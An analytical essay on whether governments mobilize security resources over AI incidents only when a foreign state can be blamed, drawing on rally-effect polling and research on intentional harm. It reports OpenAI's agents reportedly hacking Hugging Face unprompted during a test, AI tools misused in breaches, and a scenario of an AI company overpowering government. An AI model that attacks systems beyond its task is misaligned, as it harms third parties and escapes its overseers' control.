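# Does a security mobilization over AI need a foreign adversary to blame?

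## The claim and what it would take to refute it

Governments respond to some shocks by creating agencies, spending heavily and changing laws within months, and to others by only holding a hearing. One explanation is that the public and the security services mobilize only if they can name a hostile state. Artificial intelligence is a hard case for this explanation because a foreign intelligence service and a domestic company can cause much the same harm.

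Two events in 2026 show the contrast. In July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in by an autonomous attacker whose origin it did not know. Five days later OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said its own AI agents had done it during a test of their hacking skills, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps toward a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In December US officials linked China to break-ins at the FBI and the CIA in which the hackers used an AI tool called Artex, according to *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

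### Mobilization, regulation and approval

A security mobilization is a rapid shift of money, legal powers and organization toward a threat, with defence, intelligence or homeland-security bodies mainly in charge. A regulatory response consists of rules, inspections, investigations and liability aimed at the party whose conduct caused the harm. A rally effect is a short-lived rise in a leader's approval after a crisis, which pollsters detect by comparing surveys taken before and after.

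A regulatory response, a security mobilization and a rise in presidential approval can each happen without the others. After OpenAI's disclosure, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee summoned its chief executive to a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data, as Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) recounts. Those are the first steps of a regulatory response, and no defence or intelligence body led them. The reverse had happened in June, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to harden their networks against AI-powered attacks and to build a classified process for evaluating the most capable models, but expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Kahn and Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. Presidential approval is even less closely tied to the other two.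 A president's ratings can jump during a crisis for which Congress appropriates nothing, and an agency can grow for years under an unpopular president.

Some proposals are hard to classify as either regulation or mobilization. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legally mandatory incident scheme for AI systems already in public use, under which a government agency would watch for threats to national security and counter them. The scheme would place some duties on companies, as regulation does, but its purpose is national security. It would count as part of a mobilization only if the agency also received new money, staff or powers to act on what it learned.

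The definition of mobilization deliberately doesn't mention an enemy. If it included "toward a hostile state", the claim would be true by definition. The definition still favours the claim a little, because defence and intelligence bodies spend most of their time on foreign states. But homeland-security bodies also deal with hurricanes, so a counterexample is at least possible.

### The argument

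Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People have to interpret a shock before it can move a state.
2. A hostile state supplies unity at home, legal authority to act, and a rival to measure oneself against.
3. Many harmful AI events will have no hostile state behind them.
4. Such events will therefore not mobilize the security establishment,
5. unless officials supply an enemy.

The opening premise draws on the study of agenda setting, or how problems come to policymakers' attention. In this field, a "focusing event" is one that is sudden, rare and harmful. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* explains that such an event can open a "window of opportunity" for policy change, though its effect varies with the time and the policy field. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most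 focusing events change the dominant issues in their policy domain. He also found that interest groups often work afterwards to expand the issue or to contain it. The premise rests on this second finding, since nobody would fight over an event whose meaning was plain to all. *Exogenous shocks or endogenous constructions?*, an editorial on wars and crises, begins with a similar puzzle, which is that the international system changed more between the end of the Cold War and the War on Terror than any shift in economic structures or national capabilities can explain.

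The interpreters frame an event when they choose which cause, culprit and remedy to put forward. They securitize an issue when they present it as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. An official can securitize a flood or a virus. Securitization is the main theoretical rival to the claim because it does not require a foreign enemy.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used two commercial AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, to steal hundreds of millions of records from nine Mexican government agencies. This was a large shock, but few people noticed it or tried to interpret it. Digital Spirits tentatively suggests, from a handful of cases, that an incident gets wide attention when somebody with authority, such as the company concerned, stresses it. If that is right, who publicizes an incident matters as well as who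 is blamed for it, and may matter more.

A foreign adversary is a state, or a group acting for it, that a government treats as hostile; some US laws define it as a country on a formal list. The usual example is the Soviet Union after it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Even if an adversary supplies unity, authority and a rival, a country might still mobilize without one. A high death toll can unite a country, emergency statutes written for floods or epidemics can give officials authority, and a government can measure itself against a target it sets. The argument that mobilization needs an adversary therefore also has to assume that nothing else does these jobs nearly as well. Its defenders seldom state this assumption, but most of the disagreement is about it.

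### Kinds of AI event

The number of AI events that involve no hostile state depends on how one classifies them. The classification depends mainly on who caused the event and whether anyone meant the harm.

| Kind of event | Who caused it | Did anyone mean harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | A government, or a group acting for it | Yes | The 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state group |
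| Crime | Private individuals or gangs | Yes | JadePuffer, a ransomware operation discovered in July 2026 |
| Negligence of a domestic firm | A company that neglected a precaution | No | The Hugging Face break-in, if OpenAI's controls were at fault |
| Accident | Nobody who could reasonably have prevented it | No | A system that develops a bias from incomplete training data |
| System acting on its own | An AI system pursuing its task by means nobody asked for | No person did | The Hugging Face break-in, on OpenAI's account |

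In the last three rows, no hostile state is behind the harm, which comes from a domestic firm, an accident or a system acting on its own. Crime doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it has a villain but no foreign government. The espionage case is not settled either. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) noted that independent agencies had not confirmed Anthropic's finding, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation".

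One event appears in two rows because informed people disagree about where it belongs. Jake Williams, a security researcher whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed, strongly suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing lab. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, stressed to them that no human was in the loop and that nobody had intended the attack. Both can be right, so which explanation an official puts first is a matter of framing. The choice matters because regulators and courts deal with negligent firms, whereas the security services might want to take over a machine that nobody controls. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty when they sorted risks by cause in *The AI Risk Repository*. They coded 21% of the risks as "Other" because the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction of people and AI, and they concede that their scheme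 simplifies.

It also matters whose model did the damage. When an attacker uses the service of a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most capable AI models of its time, the company can spot the accounts, close them and say whom it suspects, as Anthropic did in 2025. An open-weight model has public parameters, so anyone can run it outside the developer's control, and no developer can see what an attacker does with it. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI had not yet admitted responsibility, and Hugging Face could not tell which kind of model it had faced. It analysed the attack with an open-weight model because the safety filters on commercial services had blocked its requests.

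Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Among those they could code by cause, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to people, and the intentional and unintentional shares were each 35%. Those figures describe what experts worry about. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, covers events that have happened, and 988 of its incidents are classified on the same scheme. An AI system was the main cause in 699 of them and a human in 281; 560 were unintentional and 416 intentional. Only 84 concern disinformation, surveillance or influence at scale, and by subtraction about six concern cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Those are the two categories where one would look first for a foreign state.

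This supports the premise that many AI events have no hostile state behind them, with some reservations. Software assigned the categories, and the sample is uneven because people submit reports voluntarily. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, which applies a language model to the same database, puts the intentional share at about half. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the shares of intentional and human-caused incidents have both grown every year since 2021. The scheme also doesn't distinguish states from other human causes, and a simple count gives a deepfake scam the same weight as a break-in at the CIA. The premise therefore seems to hold for AI events in general, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for the few grave enough to make a government act.

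### Four strengths of the claim

"Mobilization needs an adversary" can mean four different things, and an observation that refutes one of them may leave the rest standing.

Taken literally, the claim means that a foreign adversary is necessary. One clear case of a security mobilization after an event that neither the evidence nor officials linked to a hostile state would refute it. Some of the earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents that Birkland studied in *After Disaster* changed public policy without an enemy, but a change such as a stricter rule for tankers is regulation, not a security mobilization. A closer test came in June 2026, when the US government put temporary export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards of one of them. No foreign attack prompted the controls, but they lasted only two weeks. Export controls also exist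 to keep technology out of foreign hands, so a defender of the claim could argue that using them implied a foreign adversary.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) has the same ambiguity. It argues that an AI able to automate military research would warrant close oversight by the national security community and perhaps nationalization, partly because a stolen copy could start a destructive race with a foreign power. In another of its scenarios, the leaders of an AI company seek power for themselves and overpower the government, with no foreign power involved. If security agencies mobilized over a threat like that, it would show that a foreign adversary isn't necessary.

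A bolder claim is that naming a hostile state is enough to bring on mobilization. A serious event that a government publicly blamed on such a state and then did little about would refute it. The espionage campaign of 2025 looks like one. By Digital Spirits' account, the biggest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025) noted that the federal cybersecurity agency had lost more than a third of its staff that year. After the December break-ins, the president was dismissive, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*.

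A defender of the claim can fairly reply that neither case tests what follows a formal accusation. Attribution involves finding that a particular actor is responsible for an event and, separately, deciding to announce it. In 2025 a company made the announcement. In December officials spoke to a newspaper, and the FBI's public alert about Artex named no state as responsible for the break-ins. But restricting the claim to formal accusations creates a new problem, because a government that already wants to act has more reason to accuse. Even if mobilization followed every accusation, it would be unclear which had caused the other.

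A weaker version of the claim is that an adversary only makes mobilization larger. No single case can refute this. Refuting it would take pairs of events with similar harm and surprise, one with a hostile state behind it and one without, and a comparison of the money, powers and staff mobilized in, say, the year after each. If the events without an adversary led to as much mobilization or more, the claim would fail. Good pairs are scarce, and the comparison is confounded because a state that has struck once may strike again, so a government might spend more simply because it expects more harm. An accident that is likely to recur would be a better comparison, such as one caused by a flaw in a widely used AI system.

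In the weakest version of the claim, a foreign adversary affects only the kind of response. Security bodies take the lead when there is a foreign state to blame, and regulators do when there is not. This would be wrong if the kind of response did not depend on who was to blame. Early reactions in Congress are mixed. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Greg Casar asked for mandatory independent testing, and after the December break-ins, Representative Bennie Thompson wanted the cybersecurity agency rebuilt. Both reactions fit the claim. But when Anthropic blamed China in 2025, Senator Chris Murphy called for AI regulation. Three statements from members of one party are weak evidence, and what agencies and legislatures went on to do is much stronger evidence.

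The exception at the end of the argument, "unless officials supply an enemy", could make any of these versions impossible to refute, because after almost every large programme one can find an official who mentioned Moscow or Beijing. The claim is testable only if the official must have named the state before or while the money and powers moved, and used it to argue for them. The enemy must also be a foreign adversary in the sense defined above. Someone who counts a disease, a company or the AI system itself as the enemy may be describing something real, but has conceded that a foreign state is unnecessary.

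## Rally-round-the-flag effects and whether they need a foreign enemy

The second premise of the argument is that a hostile state supplies unity at home. Polls give reason to doubt it. Gallup has asked Americans since the 1940s whether they approve of the way the president is doing his job, and most clashes with other countries hardly change the figure. Leaders have also gained approval after events that had no foreign state behind them.

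### What counts as a rally event

The political scientist John Mueller introduced the phrase "rally round the flag" to his field in a 1970 article on the popularity of presidents from Truman to Johnson. He wanted to explain interruptions in the usual decline of a president's rating over his term. Murray (2017), in *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, quotes his three conditions for a rally event. The event must be international, it must involve the United States and particularly the president directly, and it must be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused".

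*Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) lists the five kinds of event Mueller had in mind: sudden military interventions, such as Korea in 1950; major diplomatic actions, such as the announcement of the Truman Doctrine in 1947; dramatic technological developments, such as Sputnik; summit meetings with Soviet leaders; and big developments in a war already under way, such as the Tet offensive of 1968. Richard Brody later extended the record to Nixon, Ford, Carter and Reagan. He found approval was as likely to fall as to rise after summits and wartime developments. More than three-quarters of the 45 interventions, diplomatic actions and technological developments set off rallies.

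Mueller defined rally events as international, so his list excludes floods and domestic bombings and can't show whether domestic shocks have the same effect. His definition doesn't require an enemy, though. He found that the public reacted to good and bad international events in about the same way, and he also counted the start of each presidential term as a rally point, partly for technical reasons.

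Borker, Kriesberg and Abdul-Quader (1985), in *Conciliation, Confrontation, and Approval of the President*, tested whether rallies depend on hostility. They sorted rally events into confrontations with a foreign adversary and conciliatory acts, such as a treaty with an adversary or mediation between two of them, and reran Mueller's regression separately for each president. Under Eisenhower, Johnson and Nixon, approval rose immediately after conciliatory events. It didn't rise after confrontations, and under Eisenhower and Nixon it fell. Kennedy and Carter gained from confrontations but not noticeably from conciliation. Borker and colleagues attributed Kennedy's result to the Cuban missile crisis, which was dramatic and ended well, and Carter's to a public that already thought he was soft. In January 1978, 45% of Americans said he was not tough enough with the Soviet Union and 5% said he was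 too tough.

Each president faced only a handful of such events, so these estimates are rough, but they still count against the idea that a president needs a hostile act to gain approval. However, a treaty with Moscow may be dramatic only because Moscow is an enemy. Foreign policy events therefore can't settle whether a foreign adversary is necessary, and the question has to be tested with domestic events.

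### Why approval rises

Mueller's phrase suggests patriotism as an explanation. In a crisis people identify with the nation, and therefore with the president who stands for it. Hetherington and Nelson trace this to the American constitution, which gives one person both the partisan role of a British prime minister and the ceremonial role of the monarch. The ceremonial role becomes more prominent for a while during a crisis.

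Brody objected that a patriotic reflex would predict rallies that never happened. When North Korea seized an American ship, the Pueblo, in 1968, Lyndon Johnson got no rally, but Gerald Ford got one when Cambodia seized the Mayaguez in 1975. He attributed rallies instead to what the public hears. When a crisis breaks suddenly, the president has nearly all the information, and opposition leaders, who don't want to be proved wrong, keep quiet or say something vaguely supportive. Reporters mostly relay the debate among officials in Washington, so they have little criticism to report. The public then gets an unusually favourable picture of the president and rates him more highly. If opposition leaders do criticize him, reporters relay the criticism and there is no rally.

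Hetherington and Nelson object first that the two cases were not alike, because Ford sent Marines to recover his ship while Johnson left the Pueblo in North Korean hands. They also argue that opposition leaders' silence may be a result of the rally. When the Republican candidate John Connally criticized Carter the day after Iranians took American hostages in 1979, the public reacted so badly that he reversed himself and urged everyone to support the president. Democratic leaders who attacked Reagan over the invasion of Grenada retreated similarly. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that patriotism explains why rallies begin, and that the behaviour of opposition leaders largely explains how long they last. Brody later accepted part of this argument, at least for the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

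A more recent account treats the public as less gullible. In *The Benefit of the Doubt*, Colaresi (2007) asks why voters in a democracy, who ought to hold their leaders to account, seem to back them by reflex in a crisis. He argues that a president knows things about a foreign threat that voters cannot check, so they have to judge whether he is acting on that information honestly. In Murray's summary, voters are warier of a president who is losing popularity, facing a scandal or nearing an election, because he would have a motive to manufacture a crisis.

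These accounts differ in how much they depend on an enemy. The patriotism account depends on one most, since psychologists have found that people under threat tend to identify with their own group and vilify outsiders, and threat also makes people angry at whoever caused it. But the sociologist Lewis Coser, whom Murray quotes, required only an outside threat that people see as concerning the whole group, which might include an epidemic. Brody's account requires only that the opposition keep quiet. Colaresi's requires a leader who plausibly knows more than the public does. Intelligence agencies normally give leaders that advantage with foreign threats, but leaders may not have it in an AI accident, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had the best information.

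*Rallying around the President* (2016) compares wars and security crises from 1950 to 2006 and argues that Americans rally when their nation's standing among other nations is at issue. In some cases they saw a chance to recover damaged national honour. In others the president led an internationally authorized coalition against a foreign country as "leader of the free world". If this is correct, a foreign state matters as a rival for prestige, and a threat that leaves national prestige untouched would do little to rally the public.

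### How large rallies are

Gallup put George W. Bush's approval at 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at 86% a few days after them. By 22 September it was 90%, the highest Gallup had recorded for any president. Hetherington and Nelson note that the 35-point jump was nearly double the previous record, the 18 points his father gained on launching Operation Desert Storm in January 1991. The younger Bush's rating took nearly six months to fall to 80% and was still 68% in November 2002. Kennedy's gain in the Cuban missile crisis, when the foreign threat was arguably greater, was about a third as large and had nearly vanished within eight months.

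The rally after September 2001 is a poor guide to the ordinary case. Early researchers chose memorable crises and put the typical gain in presidential approval at five to seven points. Later researchers avoided this selection bias by taking every case from lists others had compiled, and the average shrank. Brad Lian and John Oneal examined all major American deployments of force short of combat from 1950 to 1984. By Murray's account, they found an average change of zero, and of two to three points for well-publicized deployments. Oneal and Bryan, in *The rally 'round the flag effect in U.S. foreign policy crises, 1950–1985*, studied all 41 crises of that period and found an average gain of 1.4 points. Publicity made the biggest difference, and the gain was more than 8 points when the president's main response made the headlines of the *New York Times*.

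*Patriotism or Opinion Leadership* (Baker and Oneal, 2001) examines all 193 militarized disputes between the United States and other countries from 1933 to 1992. A militarized dispute is one in which a state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Presidential approval rose by an average of about 3.5 points for disputes that arose during a crisis but not during a war already in progress, and Baker and Oneal estimated that a president could count on no more than 5 points even in the best circumstances. Only full-scale wars, which made up 2% of the cases, consistently produced sizable rallies. Rallies were also more likely when the White House tried to draw attention to the dispute, which is consistent with people taking their cue from politicians.

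Nearly all of this evidence is American, but Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, studied 46 militarized disputes using 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries. They used natural experiments, in which an event researchers did not arrange takes the place of random assignment, to separate the disputes' effects from those of other changes. On average, the disputes lowered support for national leaders, by an amount that depended on the circumstances. This average doesn't rule out a large rally in one of the disputes.

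Each of these disputes had a foreign opponent that the government could name, and usually did. Yet the averages are not well above zero, which suggests that naming a hostile state does little to unite a country unless the threat is also very large and very public.

### Who changes their mind

The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 was also a surprise that killed thousands, yet Franklin Roosevelt's approval rose by only 12 points. In *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon*, Baum asks why Bush's gain was nearly three times as large. He starts from the fact that people who already approve of a president can't raise his approval rating. A rally has to come from people who don't approve, mainly those close to changing their minds, whom Baum calls marginal disapprovers. Most of them belong to the opposition party or to no party, because most of the president's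 own party already approves of him. From 1953 to 1998, an average of 81% of Republicans approved of Republican presidents and 72% of Democrats approved of Democratic ones.

Oddly, this implies that a president should gain most from a crisis when times are bad. A weak economy pushes people who were mildly favourable into mild disapproval, and a crisis can win them back. Roosevelt already had more than 70% approval before Pearl Harbor, so he had few people left to win over. Baum examined all major American uses of force between 1953 and 1998 and found that readiness to rally did vary between groups, depending on political and economic circumstances and on how closely people followed politics.

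Hetherington and Nelson compare polls taken a month before the September 11, 2001 attacks and ten days after them. Approval of President Bush rose by 9 points among Republicans, from 89% to 98%. It rose by 38 points among independents, from 53% to 91%, and by 56 points among Democrats, from 28% to 84%.

A hypothetical example shows how polarization affects this arithmetic. Two countries each have 100 voters, of whom 40 belong to the president's party, 20 are independents and 40 belong to the opposition. When a foreign power attacks, everyone who weakly disapproved of the president switches to approval, but nobody who strongly disapproved does.

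| Party group (invented figures) | Mild divisions: approve before | Weak disapprovers | Approve after | Polarized: approve before | Weak disapprovers | Approve after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's party (40 voters) | 32 | 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Independents (20 voters) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Opposition (40 voters) | 16 | 12 | 28 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone (100 voters) | 58 | 21 | 79 | 46 | 7 | 53 |

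Where divisions are mild, the president gains 21 points, 12 of them from the opposition. In the polarized country, the same attack by the same enemy gains him 7, even though he started with more critics to win over (54 compared with 42). Most of those critics firmly dislike him, and the attack does not change their minds.

The example is too strict in assuming that strong disapprovers never change their minds. In August 2001, about 72% of Democrats did not approve of Bush, and more than three-quarters of that group approved of him by late September. They can't all have been undecided. A big enough shock evidently wins over people whom a smaller one would not. Polarization therefore means a president needs a bigger shock to get a rally, but it may not eliminate rallies altogether.

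Politicians have changed along with voters. Computer analysis of the Congressional Record shows that members of Congress used to speak of a foreign adversary in somewhat less partisan language when the United States was in a crisis with it. They no longer do, and many recent crises have coincided with more partisan language. In Gallup's figures, a crisis still narrows the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of the president, but the gap soon reopens, and its size depends far more on divisions between the parties' politicians and on approaching elections than on crises.

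China is the foreign adversary American officials would most likely name after an AI event, so it matters whether a Chinese threat can unite Americans. In a survey experiment, 2,500 American adults read intelligence reports about threats from China, with details varied at random. Reading about the threat did not make them less hostile to the other party. Their views of China converged when the information came from nonpartisan experts, but moved further apart when the same information came with a cue from a party politician. A survey can't reproduce the fear that follows a real attack, but it resembles how the public usually learns of a foreign hacking campaign, which is from an official or a newspaper, with no visible damage.

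The 2026 war with Iran was a harder test, since it involved open fighting against a state that Americans have regarded as an enemy since 1979. *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier, 2026) reports a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs, taken nearly three months after the United States and Israel launched joint strikes. In the poll, 90% of Democrats disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of the conflict, while 73% of Republicans approved. Independents disapproved by 62% to 23%. Cassier calls the rally effect "largely absent".

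This is one poll, and its question was about the war rather than the president in general. It also does not compare opinion before and after the strikes, as measuring a rally requires. A gain in the first week could have disappeared by May, although most of Bush's 2001 gain remained after three months. The United States also attacked first. Murray notes that presidents gain more from force they can present as defensive, so the Iran war is weaker evidence of what would follow an attack on American soil.

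### An enemy without a rally

Mueller included Sputnik in his list of rally events, but Eisenhower got no rally from it. The Soviet Union launched the satellite on 4 October 1957 and a much heavier one a month later. Eisenhower's approval hardly moved that autumn, and by April 1958 it had fallen to the lowest level of his presidency.

Eisenhower's low approval in April 1958 can't be attributed to Sputnik alone, because a recession had begun in August 1957 and lasted until that spring, and voters punish presidents for recessions. His flat approval in the first weeks after the launch is better evidence of Sputnik's effect, because unemployment had not yet risen far. By Baum's reasoning, a weakening economy should, if anything, have given Eisenhower more weak disapprovers to win back.

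The opposition spoke out after the Sputnik launch. According to American Heritage, Senator Stuart Symington, a possible Democratic candidate for 1960, demanded a special session of Congress. Eisenhower refused, and he declined to give a televised speech for fear of seeming alarmist. His news conference five days after the launch was among the most hostile of his presidency, according to his biographer Stephen Ambrose. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* describes media outlets attacking the administration, the military establishment and even the complacency of the American people.

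So each explanation of rallies would have predicted trouble for Eisenhower. His critics spoke up, he did not try to dramatize the event, and he took no bold action that could restore the country's prestige. Everyone knew who the adversary was, but Americans directed much of their anger at their own government for letting the adversary get ahead.

Something similar happened in August 2021, when a bomb at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members. Inside Elections' *RIP, Rally ’Round the Flag* recalls that several Republicans called on President Biden to resign within hours. His approval rating was already falling, partly because of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, so it is hard to say how much the bombing affected it, but there was no rally. If a foreign intelligence service used an American company's AI in a break-in, people would likewise ask who had failed to prevent it.

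### Rallies without a foreign enemy

Across eleven heads of government, in countries such as Australia, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, daily approval ratings rose with the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases in the first 120 days of 2020. Nobody had attacked these countries, and in most of them the government did not blame a foreign state. In some, opposition parties backed the emergency measures or at least refrained from criticizing them, as Brody's account requires.

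Many western Europeans also trusted their governments more after lockdowns began. It is less clear whether they were rewarding the measures or reacting to the danger. In the Netherlands, trust seems to have followed the rise in infections more than the lockdown, which fits the idea that a threat to the whole group is enough to cause a rally. Trust in the government rose strongly in Austria but far less in France, although President Macron had repeatedly told the French they were at war. In the United States, Trump's Gallup approval rating rose from 44% to 49%.

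The claim that rallies need a foreign enemy is about foreign states, so counting the virus as the enemy does not defend it. A better objection to the pandemic evidence is that leaders may have gained support because people were frightened, confined to their homes and dependent on the government for information, and few other emergencies have all of those features.

Norway's experience in 2011 shows that citizens can draw together against one of their own. On 22 July, Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist, set off a bomb in Oslo's government quarter and then shot people at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. He killed 77 people in the two attacks. In surveys over the following weeks, Norwegians reported more trust in one another and in their institutions than before. Trust in Norway was already high, however, and one country's experience is weak evidence. The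 case also can't show whether people would draw together with nobody to condemn, a question on which COVID-19 is better evidence.

Neither case means that every disaster produces a rally. Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people on the Gulf coast in August 2005, but Bush, who had received the record rally of 2001, got nothing comparable. Critics attacked the federal response within days, and by November his approval was below 40%. The Iraq war and high fuel prices were also hurting him, so the storm accounts for only part of the loss.

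The absence of an enemy could explain the contrast between 2001 and 2005, but it can't explain the contrast between Katrina and the pandemic, since a foreign enemy caused neither. Two other differences seem more useful for explaining that contrast. The virus threatened everyone, whereas the storm hit one region and its poorest residents hardest. And in 2005 attention turned almost at once to the government's own failure, while in the spring of 2020 people had yet to judge most governments. The government's own role was also a problem on 6 January 2021, when rioters attacked the Capitol, a national symbol. The president had encouraged the crowd beforehand, and Inside Elections cites Gallup figures that show his approval falling from 39% to 34%.

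If these differences are the ones that matter, an AI accident could raise public support for a government even if no foreign state was behind it, as long as the accident endangered most of the population and the government did not look responsible. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 harmed particular companies and agencies, and most people had no reason to feel threatened.

### What a rally buys

Hetherington and Nelson looked for effects beyond the president's approval rating and found that trust in government also jumped. In March 2001, 30% of Americans said they trusted the government to do what was right at least most of the time. Two weeks after the September 11 attacks the figure was 64%, higher than at any time since the mid-1960s, even though the government had just failed to protect them. It fell to 49% by December and was close to its March 2001 level by July 2002.

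An ABC News poll from January 2002 suggests why. Only 38% of respondents gave a trusting answer when asked about the government's handling of the economy, health care and other social issues, but 69% did when asked about national security and the war on terrorism. People were judging government on the subject that filled the news rather than trusting it more on everything, and their general trust dropped as their attention returned to other things.

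This kind of trust is useful to a government that wants a security mobilization, and so is the opposition's silence on security. Through 2002 Democratic leaders criticized Bush over energy policy, corporate scandals and the economy, but most of them kept supporting his conduct of the war on terrorism, including his increasingly assertive policy toward Iraq. A president in that position can ask for money and powers and meet little resistance, as long as he asks soon and presents the request as a matter of security.

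A rally does much less for a president's party than for the president. The share of Americans who called themselves Republicans was 32% just before and just after the September 11 attacks. Republicans gained seats in both houses of Congress in 2002, but Hetherington and Nelson credit Bush's own campaigning and describe the rally's benefits as personal to him. Small rallies do little even for the president. Murray uses them to explain why decades of research into whether leaders start conflicts to distract voters has produced inconsistent results. A minor clash gains a leader a point or two of approval, and a major war may eventually ruin him. In the last step of the argument, officials supply an enemy when an event has none. An official who did so to become popular would probably be disappointed, though he might still want the legal powers or the budget that an enemy can justify.

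Governments have also mobilized without a rally, or with only a slight one. Congress created new agencies in 1958, when Eisenhower's approval was near its lowest, and the Trump administration began a crash programme to develop vaccines in 2020, when Trump's approval had risen by only a few points. In both cases, leaders of both parties already wanted something done. A president with that kind of agreement in Congress can act without a jump in the polls, but one who faces a hostile Congress needs a rally large enough to make his opponents afraid to vote against him.

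## Why a deliberate enemy moves people more than an accident

Psychologists can isolate the effect of an enemy by telling different people about the same harm and changing only whether somebody meant it. Polls taken before and after a crisis can't do this, because crises also differ in how many people they kill, how suddenly they come and who governs at the time. The experiments support three explanations of why an enemy moves people: intended harm looks larger, it makes people angry, and people who feel helpless find an enemy easier to face than bad luck. None of these explanations requires the enemy to be a foreign state.

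### Intended harm looks larger

*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) reported five studies with 675 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one study, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose to make the employees work harder in future. The loss was the same in both versions, but people who thought he meant it rated the harm 39% larger, according to Scientific American Mind's *A “Blame Bias” Distorts Our Judgment*.

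The harm may really have been larger in the second version, since employees who learn that their boss cheated them lose trust as well as money. Two further studies avoid this problem by asking participants to add up listed costs. Participants read about a town with a crippling water shortage, watched costs flash up on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and then estimated the total. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that people who thought a drought was to blame came within about $100 of the right answer, while people who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose guessed about $2,200 too high. Paying them for accuracy didn't remove the error. Neither did giving them a separate space for punitive damages, so they weren't simply inflating the total to punish him. Ames and Fiske think that people who want to blame someone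 exaggerate the damage as they build a case against him.

Suppose people typically overestimated deliberate harm by 39%, and governments ranked threats by how harmful they looked. An attack that did $100 million of damage would rank level with an accident that did $139 million, and below one that did $200 million. An exaggeration of that size could decide a close funding contest between two programmes, but it couldn't explain why a country spends heavily on one threat and almost nothing on another that does far more harm.

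### Anger and fear

Anger might explain more of the difference. WashU's *Anger drives support for wartime presidents* (2010) describes experiments by the psychologist Alan Lambert and his students. They first measured how 136 college students felt about George W. Bush and his military policies. A random group then watched eight minutes of a CNN documentary about the September 11 attacks while the rest solved anagrams. The film made its viewers much angrier, and most of them warmed to Bush and his military policies, including many who had disliked him. Their views on abortion and school prayer didn't change. When Lambert's team separated the two emotions statistically, anger raised support for the president and anxiety slightly lowered it. Lambert thinks anxiety had this effect because anxious people avoid risks such as war.

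*Healthcare vs. Hawkishness* (Eadeh, 2017) describes the team's last experiment, in which some participants recalled a time when someone had treated them unfairly, for example at work, and then read about an invented politician with hawkish views. Their anger raised their support for him, although it had nothing to do with terrorism. This is good evidence that anger itself contributes to support for hawkish politicians, since unfair treatment at work has no bearing on whether a country needs an army. It also means that people can become more hawkish without any new hostile act by a foreign state.

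The best-known study of fear and anger outside the laboratory took place in November 2001, when 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 took part from home (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, 2003). The researchers used news clips that had aroused either fear or anger in pilot tests (one of the researchers, quoted in Schneier, *Security Perception*, 2008). *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner and colleagues, 2003) reports that fear raised people's estimates of the risk and their plans for precautions, and that anger lowered both. Angry people nevertheless supported tougher policies than frightened people did (ScienceNOW, *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk*, 2003). The experiment had no emotionally neutral group, so it shows how angry and frightened people differed but not how far either group had moved from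 normal. When the researchers aroused the emotions again in part of the sample a year later, estimates of risk followed the same pattern.

Anger made people tougher and less worried. A security mobilization usually combines measures that retaliate against whoever did the harm with measures that protect against the next event, such as hardened networks, stockpiles and inspections. Lerner's results suggest that anger should increase support for the first kind and fear for the second. An accident can frighten people as much as an attack can, so an enemy may be more important for retaliation than for preparation, though nobody seems to have tested this with actual spending.

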